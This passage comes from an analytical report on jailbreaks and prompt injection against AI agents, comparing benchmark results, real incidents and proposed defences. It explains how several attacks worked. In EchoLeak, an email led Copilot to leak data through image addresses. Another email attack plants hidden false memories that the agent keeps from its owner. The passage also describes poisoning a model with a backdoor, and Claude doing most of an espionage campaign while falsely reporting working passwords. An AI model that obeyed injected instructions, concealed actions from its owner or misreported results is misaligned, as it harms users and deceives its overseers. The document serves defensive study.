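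In the coding test with the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Every successful attack came through the older Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that one of Anthropic's classifiers flags as possible cyber threats. The service passed about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, which implies that nearly nine in ten of those attacks succeeded.

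The zero may understate Fable 5.1's vulnerability, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. Even so, a test of Fable 5.1 without the fallback would have missed the weakness of the product as a whole. Anthropic added the classifier to prevent misuse, but in this test it gave injection attackers an easier target. On the fixed benchmark, the fallback made no measurable difference.

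The next table compares three Claude models. The chat figures are for plain harmful requests without a system prompt, and the injection figures are for single attempts without Anthropic's injection detectors. Anthropic ran the chat and misuse tests without its usual extra safeguards, but the injection tests include the fallback.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful chat requests | Refusals of malicious coding tasks | Refusals of malicious computer-use tasks | Successful injections, coding | Successful injections, browser |
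|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 2.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% | 19.5% | 0.3% |

The three models scored within about two points of each other in chat, so their chat scores do little to predict how they differ elsewhere. Opus 5 was the most likely to refuse malicious computer-use tasks but the least likely to refuse malicious coding tasks. Sonnet 5 resisted injections best in both columns but was no better than the others at refusing malicious users overall.

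A newer model can even resist injections better than its predecessor but jailbreaks less well. In Franco's jailbreak tests, persuasive messages worked better against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, though the newer model faced a newer attacker. On Gray Swan's injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious agent requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

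To resist an injection, a model has to keep following its user and ignore instructions from a third party, whereas resisting a jailbreak requires it to refuse its user. Training a model to follow its user more closely could therefore improve its injection results without helping against jailbreaks, and might even make jailbreaks easier.

The kind of agent matters too, and a good result for one evidently doesn't guarantee a good result for another on the same model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The same model withstood 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's email challenge.

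Comparisons between developers are also hard to interpret because their models were tested under different conditions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models appeared much more resistant than other companies' models. The most resistant of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance of failing within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with its standard classifiers and without injection detectors, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had targeted while devising the attacks, since these would have been at a disadvantage.

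### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would keep the model, its reasoning setting and its safeguards the same, and change only the system around it. Testers would choose the harmful goals before seeing any results, and give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same freedom to adapt against the model alone in chat and against the agent. They would also repeat the attack on the model alone to find out how much success varies by chance. For each goal, they would report whether the attack succeeded only in chat, only in the agent, in both or in neither.

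Testers could also add the parts of the agent one at a time. They might begin with ordinary text of the same length as the agent's context, then add tool descriptions, working tools and finally memory. If attacks succeeded more often as soon as the tool descriptions were added, running the tools could not have caused the increase.

A jailbreak is the wrong baseline for indirect injection because comparing jailbreak and injection rates changes both the attacker and the system at once. A closer match would be a chat in which the user pastes in a document containing a stranger's instruction and asks for a summary. Testers could then keep the attacker, the victim and the injected text the same when they moved to an agent.

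The table shows how closely the main comparisons match their two settings.

| Comparison | Harmful goals | Attacker's effort | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicaksono and colleagues | Testers chose the goals for the agent by their results on the model alone | Four rounds alone, then five at each of 29 steps | The same judge and scale |
| Gupta and colleagues | The same, with different wording | One request in each setting | Refusal in chat, unsafe calls with tools |
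| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 | Different | Different attackers and numbers of attempts | Useful answers in chat, obeyed injections in agents |

Gupta and colleagues come closest to answering this question, but their results cover only malicious users, small or older models and very simple agents. A developer who wants to know whether the email assistant will leak contracts still has to test the complete assistant, with its tools and system prompt.

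Baek and colleagues found that studies are hard to compare or reproduce because they use different measures and keep incomplete records of agents' internal state. Research has also concentrated on agents' inputs. Of the 85 papers reviewed in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 65.9% cover the layer that receives inputs, and only four (4.7%) cover the layer that carries out actions.

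## Which of these attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

There are three kinds of evidence from outside the laboratory, which news reports often fail to distinguish. Most of the famous cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product that people use, normally with the researchers' own accounts and data. In an attempt in the wild, a real attacker tries the attack, but nobody has reported any harm from it. In an attack with confirmed victims, someone has lost data, money or control of a system.

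### EchoLeak and its successors

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a user's mail, files and chats. The attack began with one email to an employee. Its text seemed to address the human reader and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email and internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the material out without the employee clicking anything.

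Two ordinary filters should have prevented this attack. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The page also loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would forward the request to the attacker. The attack abused Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

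The table lists several demonstrations that Willison collected in 2026. In each one, the model followed instructions that a stranger had planted.

| Product | Where the text was | What turned obedience into harm | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, a mail assistant | An email | It could read the whole inbox, and could load images from a Google address that also stores submitted forms | Fixed |
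| Snowflake Cortex, a data company's agent | The description file of a code repository | Its list of safe commands let a dangerous command hide inside a harmless one | Fixed |
| Claude's chat service | A web page that only Claude could see | It knew facts about the user, and could spell them out by following a chain of links | Anthropic stopped it from following links found in fetched pages |
| Copilot for Word | A document used as source material | It could edit the user's draft, and copied the hidden instructions into it | No complete fix after 144 days |

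The three repairs blocked the means of doing harm but left the model just as likely to obey an attacker's instructions. The same approach would not suit Word, because it would block copying from one document to another, which is what people use the assistant for. That may be why Microsoft had no complete fix.

Browser agents give an attacker access to more because they act through accounts the user is already logged in to. Notebookcheck describes an August 2026 demonstration by the security firm Zenity in which one email and a routine request to summarise the inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's mail and share the whole Google Drive with the attacker. The attack worked even when the assistant was set to ask before acting.

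### Coding agents

The clearest case of an indirect injection with real victims involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its maintainers had set up Claude Code to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on their public GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that each report's title went into the model's prompt and that the agent was allowed to run commands. A stranger could therefore write a title that made the agent install a package and run its code.

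The sorting job had no access to valuable credentials, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files in that store, wait for the release job to load them, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Khan reported the problem, but according to Willison the maintainers did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorized release of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, on the machines of people who updated, but did nothing worse, and Cline withdrew it. The attack began when the model followed instructions in a bug report, but either removing its permission to run commands or separating the two jobs' files would have stopped the attack.

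Other flaws in coding agents require no mistake by a model. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, which the firm AIR Security disclosed in September. Plug-in marketplaces pin each plug-in to a reviewed version. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested that version but never verified that they had received it, so an attacker could run unreviewed code with the developer's privileges. The fix is an ordinary check that the files match the pinned version.

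### Four reports from July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four pieces of research, on a browser extension, an agent's memory, a downloadable model and the connectors that link chatbots to other services. The four differ more than the headline suggests, and one is not an attack.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. In response to an earlier flaw, Anthropic stopped outside scripts from giving it arbitrary prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A click on a button on Anthropic's website starts a task. Manifold Security found that the extension doesn't check whether a person made the click, so any other extension that can run a script on that site can forge one and start a task.

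Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits badly because the prompt is Anthropic's own and the model follows it. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw in the extension's code and noted that the attack works whichever Claude model the user selects. Manifold rated the flaw's severity on the standard 10-point scale as 7.7 when the user has to approve each task and 9.6 when the user has switched on "Act without asking". The proposed repair is one line of code that rejects forged clicks. Manifold reported the flaw in May, and there was no patch as of July 14.

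The approval step may offer less protection than one would expect from the difference in scores. Anthropic published a study, which Willison relayed, to support its automatic mode for Claude Code. Only 13.6% of the study's 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command slipped into their session.

The attack on Claude for Chrome is a demonstration, but malicious extensions are common enough to make it plausible. Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* (2026) describes two extensions that copied real users' conversations with eight AI services by intercepting web traffic as it left the browser. The thieves did not need to manipulate a model.

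The Next Web's second case appears to come from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the email makes the agent save a false memory, keeps the agent from mentioning it to the user, and changes what the agent does in a later session. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write such emails by testing them on an imitation agent.

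In 56 test cases where the agent checked mail in the background, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model. This may help explain why 6,000 emails failed against Irarrázaval's assistant, although it ran a different model and had explicit rules against obeying email.

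The fault lies in the model, which treats a stranger's claim as worth remembering. The attack abuses the agent's permission to edit its own notes. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from and asking the user before making sensitive changes. When the user asked the agent to list every action it had taken, the attack's success rate fell to 1.8% for OpenClaw and 23.2% for the Sonnet 4.6 agent.

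The Next Web reports that the emails passed normal spam filters and reached an inbox connected through Google. That report is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes isolated test machines with simulated mail and leaves out spam filtering. Going by the paper's description, this is a laboratory result on real agent software.

Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security firm Semgrep retrained an open-weight model to write code with a hidden security hole. According to The Next Web, this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than £75. An attacker would put such a model, with the fault in its weights, on a download site and rely on developers being willing to use the code it writes.

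Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model, but argues that this is only mildly reassuring because nobody can reliably detect such tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real problem is integrity, which calls for records of a model's origin and proof that nobody has altered the file. Those checks would expose a doctored copy of a trusted model, but they would not help if the original developer had trained on poisoned data.

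**Changing connectors.** PromptArmor's survey *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 (37%) had changed. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it. Across all the connectors, there was a change every nine minutes on average.

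PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, did not report that any were malicious. The survey matters because a company's approval of a connector may soon be out of date, and a malicious rewrite would be hard to spot among a thousand routine ones. Invariant Labs had demonstrated a malicious rewrite in April 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). In the demonstration, a tool that offered a random daily fact later changed its description and made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker.

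In the forged click, the model behaves properly and the failure lies in what surrounds it. The Next Web wrongly concludes the same about all four cases. The false memory depends on the model obeying an email, and in the poisoned download the attacker has changed the model itself.

### Text planted on the web

Attackers have also begun to write web pages that target agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. Both pushed their pages up the search rankings and hid instructions where a person would not see them. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the genuine site.

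Zscaler then sent its own agent to the pages, using 26 different models. Four of them (15%) made the payment. Two rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. The campaigns are real attempts to attack agents, but these payments happened in Zscaler's tests, and Mascellino reports no victims. The 15% figure is not the chance of success against a real user, because people use some models more than others and most agents cannot spend money.

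Security vendors publish larger numbers. SmarterArticles cites a report by Check Point in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. A detector's count depends on its mistakes as well as on the number of attacks:

f = a·t + (1 − a)·e,

where f is the share of prompts flagged, a the share that contain an attack, t the share of attacks the detector catches, and e the share of clean prompts it flags by mistake. Suppose that f is 1% and t is 90%. If the detector never raises a false alarm, about 1.1% of prompts contain an attack. If it wrongly flags 0.9% of clean prompts, the figure is only 0.11%.

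Both of Check Point's figures measure detections, not successful attacks. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how often the model followed the attacker's instructions and how often its actions did harm. If the product blocks what it detects, the flagged prompts are mostly attacks that failed, and the successful ones are among those it missed. Detections may also rise because customers deploy more agents, researchers run more tests or the vendor improves its detector, so the figures are good evidence that the detector is flagging more text but weaker evidence that attackers are trying more often.

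### People who misuse the model directly

One unusually simple attack with confirmed victims targeted Meta's AI support bot. People asked the bot to link someone else's Instagram account to a new email address, and it did, which let them take over high-profile accounts. Willison, who at first doubted the story, thinks it barely counts as prompt injection. Meta had given the chatbot the power to skip the checks in its account recovery process. A rule in ordinary code requiring proof that the person asking owned the account would have prevented the takeovers, regardless of the model's output.

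For jailbreaks, the best evidence comes from developers, because they can read the conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a later case in which an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. The attacker may hardly have needed a jailbreak if vague prompts were enough.

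The best-known misuse case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers built their own agent system around Claude Code and connected it to common hacking tools. They told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. Their system split each intrusion into small technical tasks, so the requests the model received rarely looked like espionage.

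Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. The attribution of the attacks and the estimate of Claude's share are Anthropic's own.

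The attackers' lie about their purpose was a jailbreak, which a threat model for direct attacks covers. But the harm in that threat model is usually a forbidden answer from one conversation, and here it came from a long series of actions, many of them unremarkable on their own. A threat model for pipeline attacks covers tools and sequences of actions, but the agent's owner is normally the victim and the orchestration is trusted. In this campaign the attackers owned the agent and wrote the orchestration, and their victims were outsiders who may never have used Claude, so securing the tools against strangers would not have helped. The orchestration also helped the jailbreak work by keeping the purpose of the whole operation out of each request.

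### What goes unreported

These cases show that attacks on models and agents happen outside the laboratory and sometimes do serious harm. They do not show how often, because nobody knows how many attacks were attempted or how many agents were exposed. Attackers have no reason to announce failed attempts, and neither do researchers who test products. Irarrázaval's contest is a rare case in which someone counted the failures.

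Among the cases here, the most serious confirmed harm came from people who used a model themselves to break into other organisations. The confirmed damage from indirect injection is much milder, with the unwanted software in the Cline case as the main example. This difference may be partly real, since an attacker who controls the agent can correct its mistakes and try again. It is probably also partly because indirect injection goes undetected more often. Pipeline attacks are harder to trace than jailbreaks, and the attack that Zhang and colleagues built is designed to show the owner only an ordinary reply.

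Developers' reports cover hosted models, so they miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Careless attackers are also more likely to appear in these reports. Fadilpašić notes that the hacker who breached 14 companies left gaping holes in the operation, and a more competent attacker might have gone unnoticed.

Rehberger, the researcher whose archive got past Claude Code's automatic mode, has warned that companies assume they are secure because no attack has succeeded, and then relax their precautions. Willison had predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster involving coding agents comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and in August still hoped to be proved wrong.

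## Can jailbreaks and prompt injection be ruled out the way SQL injection was?

Web programmers found a fix that works for SQL injection, a problem much like prompt injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. In SQL injection, text that a stranger types into a form becomes part of a command.

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. The site puts whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks and sends the result to the database:

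`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

This fails when somebody searches for O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it interprets the author's name as "O" and the remaining letters as part of the command. That search only produces an error message, but a visitor who knows SQL could put a working command after the apostrophe and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

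With a parameterised query, the site sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it handles the visitor's text, which arrives separately. It only compares that text with the names in the author column, so nothing the visitor types can change the command. The programmer doesn't have to know what an attack looks like.

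### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so the recruiter has no separate channel for the CV.

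David C accepts that training and marking can make attacks harder, but sees both as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. Blocking known bad phrases is even worse because an attacker can always rephrase. David C therefore recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

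The fix is to make the user supply permission along with the file name. The compiler then uses the user's permission to save the user's output and its own permission to save its statistics. A request to save output to the billing file fails because the user has no permission for that file. This works because the compiler's code keeps the two purposes separate.

The email assistant can't easily do the same, because the code around the model can't determine whether a request to send a contract came from the owner's instructions or a stranger's email. Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what the assistant may do after it reads a stranger's text, but the model remains just as easy to confuse.

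David C says only that a complete fix may never exist. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove something stronger. They begin with the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for each token when it enters the model. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

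½ × (1 − TV),

where TV measures how far the model's internal numbers differ between the two kinds of text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Any overlap means some errors.

Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds don't separate completely, which is plausible but is much of what they needed to prove. Deeper in the network, a token's numbers also reflect its position and the surrounding text, so complete separation is possible in principle. The proof's definition of security is also odd. It requires that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory stay the same when an attacker puts the same content in a different encoding, so a model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would count as secure.

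They do identify designs that their result doesn't cover, such as separate processing for trusted and untrusted text. They also point out that ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which for decades let attackers pass off data as code. Chip makers eventually added a way to mark memory as not executable. The lack of an enforced boundary in today's models doesn't show that later models must lack one too.

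### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training the model to follow the more privileged source whenever instructions conflict.

OpenAI's version ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, the user's and finally any text that tools return. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a procedure that starts with every possible answer and goes down the ranking. At each level, the model keeps only the answers that satisfy that source's instructions, or ignores the source if no answers would remain.

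Taken literally, this rule settles conflicts but doesn't stop all injections. If the owner says "answer the suppliers" and a stranger emails "also send me the contracts", the model can do both without breaking the rule. The developer has to add a rule against following the stranger's request, or train the model to ignore all instructions in tool results.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model attacked it and kept revising the attacks based on the results. A short program graded each answer. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still worked. GPT-5-Mini also did slightly worse on a test of ordinary chat quality.

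Training can also miss whole kinds of conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI's training set nor a similar one from Nvidia covers cases where two sources set competing goals. Adding such cases improved results on four benchmarks. By contrast, developers who use parameterised queries don't have to list the kinds of attack the queries should resist.

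### Marking the data and separating it inside the model

A developer can also put markers around untrusted text, and David C cites work by Microsoft in which this made injection harder. But attackers can forge the markers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes ChatInject, an attack that makes a tool's result look like a message from a more privileged source. The better a model has learned to respect the markers, the more a successful forgery helps the attacker. Ordinary code can remove exact copies of the markers from incoming mail, but the model may still respond to imitations.

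Some researchers have therefore put the label where the attacker's text can't change it. In *ASIDE* (2025), the deployer's software labels each passage as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of the data by 90 degrees. The word "send" in an email then has a different embedding from "send" in the owner's request. The attacker can't forge this difference, but the model still has to be trained to use it.

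Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change a later stage. A model contains many attention heads, components that decide how much each earlier token affects the current computation. Their method gives each head a learned gate for untrusted text:

weight on a token ∝ exp(usual score) × gate,

where the gate lies between 0 and 1. If a head scores the owner's request and a stranger's instruction equally, a gate of 0.01 on the stranger's text leaves the owner with 99% of the weight. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the email.

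They compared this method with SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over answers that follow injected ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, first for a fixed set of attacks and then for the most successful of several attacking models trained by trial and error.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Best trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 0% | 97% |
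| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no added defence | 16% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with gates | 0% | 1% |

Anyone who ran only the fixed attacks would have concluded that GPT-OSS needed no defence. The gates did far better than SecAlign against attackers that learn, and they reduced the model's usefulness less. On one knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, SecAlign cut Llama's score from 56% to 16%, while the gates left it at 55%. ASIDE made its model nearly useless as an agent in these tests, because the model rarely produced working tool calls.

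The 10% and 1% figures may be too low, though, because an attacking model learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS had very few to learn from. When the attacker had the model's weights, the gates raised the computation needed for a 50% success rate only about threefold.

The gates can't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, because the assistant has to let a supplier's email affect its reply. Some heads must read the email, and what they pass on can influence everything the model computes afterwards. Shilov and colleagues also label the model's own output as trusted, so a stranger's instruction would gain that label if the model restated it. Closing every gate completely would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from reading its mail.

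### False claims are data too

Attacks would still be possible even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement rather than an instruction, so separation would not block it, and the agent is supposed to take such statements into account. An agent that ignores them all will refuse legitimate refunds, but if it believes them, anyone can get a refund by lying.

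One of their experiments used pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority the owner had not granted. The owner had asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and its SecAlign version replied to 88.2%. They also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the other emails. The false claim therefore made little difference, and the models mostly failed by ignoring the limits of the owner's request.

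A second experiment supports the argument better. An automated attacker that kept changing the supposed circumstances of a request succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude from an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests. Their conclusion holds only if the agent has no independent way to check a claim. A human clerk has the same problem but can phone the head of department to check. Parameterised queries don't stop lies either, since a database will store a false author name. Lies matter more with an agent because it acts on what it reads.

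### Jailbreaks cross no such boundary

A user who attempts a jailbreak is entitled to give the model instructions. A model that could perfectly distinguish the user's words from a document's would identify the request for a fraudulent letter as an instruction from its user, but it would still have to decide whether to comply.

Ranking instructions helps a little. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to do this, its rate of unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The trained model was better at keeping to the policy when a user pushed against it. But the ranking only puts the policy above the user, and the model must still judge whether a particular request breaks the policy. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a simple program can't grade them objectively.

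The same request can be harmless or harmful, depending on who asks and why. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who led the agency's taxonomy of attacks, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A historian, a student of cryptography and a thief could all send it. The model usually can't check which of them sent it, and an answer written for the historian may also help the thief.

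Experts can disagree about whether a model should have given an answer even after they have seen it. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly got it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic called this a borderline case of routine defensive work and said that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but this did not settle whether the original answers were wrong.

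### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The main version of the argument assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless words. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof the checker can verify.

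The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable:

1. Choose a large number n, and take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is one of the blocked prompts.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
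3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. Then someone could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program would be short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. So a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any x, even though it is true for infinitely many.

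This doesn't prove Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether x is harmful. And x can't be a prompt that gets past the policy, because the first step chose it from the prompts the policy blocks. All five steps would apply even to a filter that blocked every prompt, which would be useless but would let nothing through.

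A second version of the proof covers real models, which limit prompt length, and it has the same gap. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody could ever compile it, but that practical obstacle doesn't make the list logically impossible.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a narrower result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. For a model that could output any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for "programs that will ever take a harmful action", because a program may run for any length of time before it does harm. For a policy like that, a filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block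 infinitely many harmless outputs.

This rules out a perfect filter for some policies, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a smaller share of outputs than that rate. The filter approves a long but finite list of nearly all the harmless outputs the model will produce, and blocks everything else. They also show that no general method can construct such filters for a policy if no algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids.

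### What it costs to find the prompt

Even if every model does have some prompt that breaks it, as Vassilev concludes, attackers may not be able to find it. Similarly, every encrypted message has a key that opens it, and an attacker could in principle guess the key. But trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years, so banks rely on such keys.

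Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing an attack. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating regularly and preparing to recover quickly, to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This advice would be sensible even without the theorem. Resilient Cyber goes too far in saying that NIST has mathematically proved that jailbreaks are permanent. They may well be, but the evidence for this is that people keep finding them, rather than the proof.

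Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ,

where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an output does. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, and each success does at least $1 million of harm, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. None of the impossibility arguments says what σ is for a real attacker with a limited budget, so testers have to measure it.

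The measured costs of jailbreaking are far below those of breaking encryption. FAR.AI's testers found universal jailbreaks for two leading models at a cost of a few hundred dollars or less. Cryptographers have also spent decades looking for shortcuts to guessing a key, and they have some understanding of why the search is hard. Nobody has a comparable theory for jailbreaks, so a model that resists every current attack could become cheap to break as soon as someone finds a new one.

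## Do threat-modelling methods made for software find attacks on the model?

If nobody can rule out jailbreaks and prompt injections, the designers of an email assistant need to work out where these attacks could happen before building it. Software engineers have a standard method for finding threats at the design stage, called STRIDE after the six classes of threat it covers: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026).

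### STRIDE on the email assistant

The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram. According to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, the diagram shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes (components that transform or route data), data stores, and the flows of data between them. The analyst also marks the trust boundaries, and every flow that crosses one needs authentication, authorization and validation.

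The analyst then searches the diagram for threats of each class. In the per-element version of the method, the analyst checks a process for all six classes and other elements for fewer. For example, a data flow has no identity to fake, so the analyst considers only whether someone could alter it, read it or cut it off.

Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, applied this version to a medical assistant and had to decide what kind of element a language model is. They drew it as a process because it actively handles requests. If they had drawn it as a data store, the method would not have led them to consider spoofing or elevation of privilege.

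In the email assistant's diagram, the external entities are the owner, the people who write to the owner, and the suppliers of the model and add-ons. The orchestration code, the model and the tools are processes, and the inbox, files and notes are data stores. The table gives one threat from each class.

| Class | Threat to the email assistant | A possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a supplier's address | Check that the message came from the supplier's mail server |
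| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the assistant's saved notes | Restrict who can write to the notes, and record each change |
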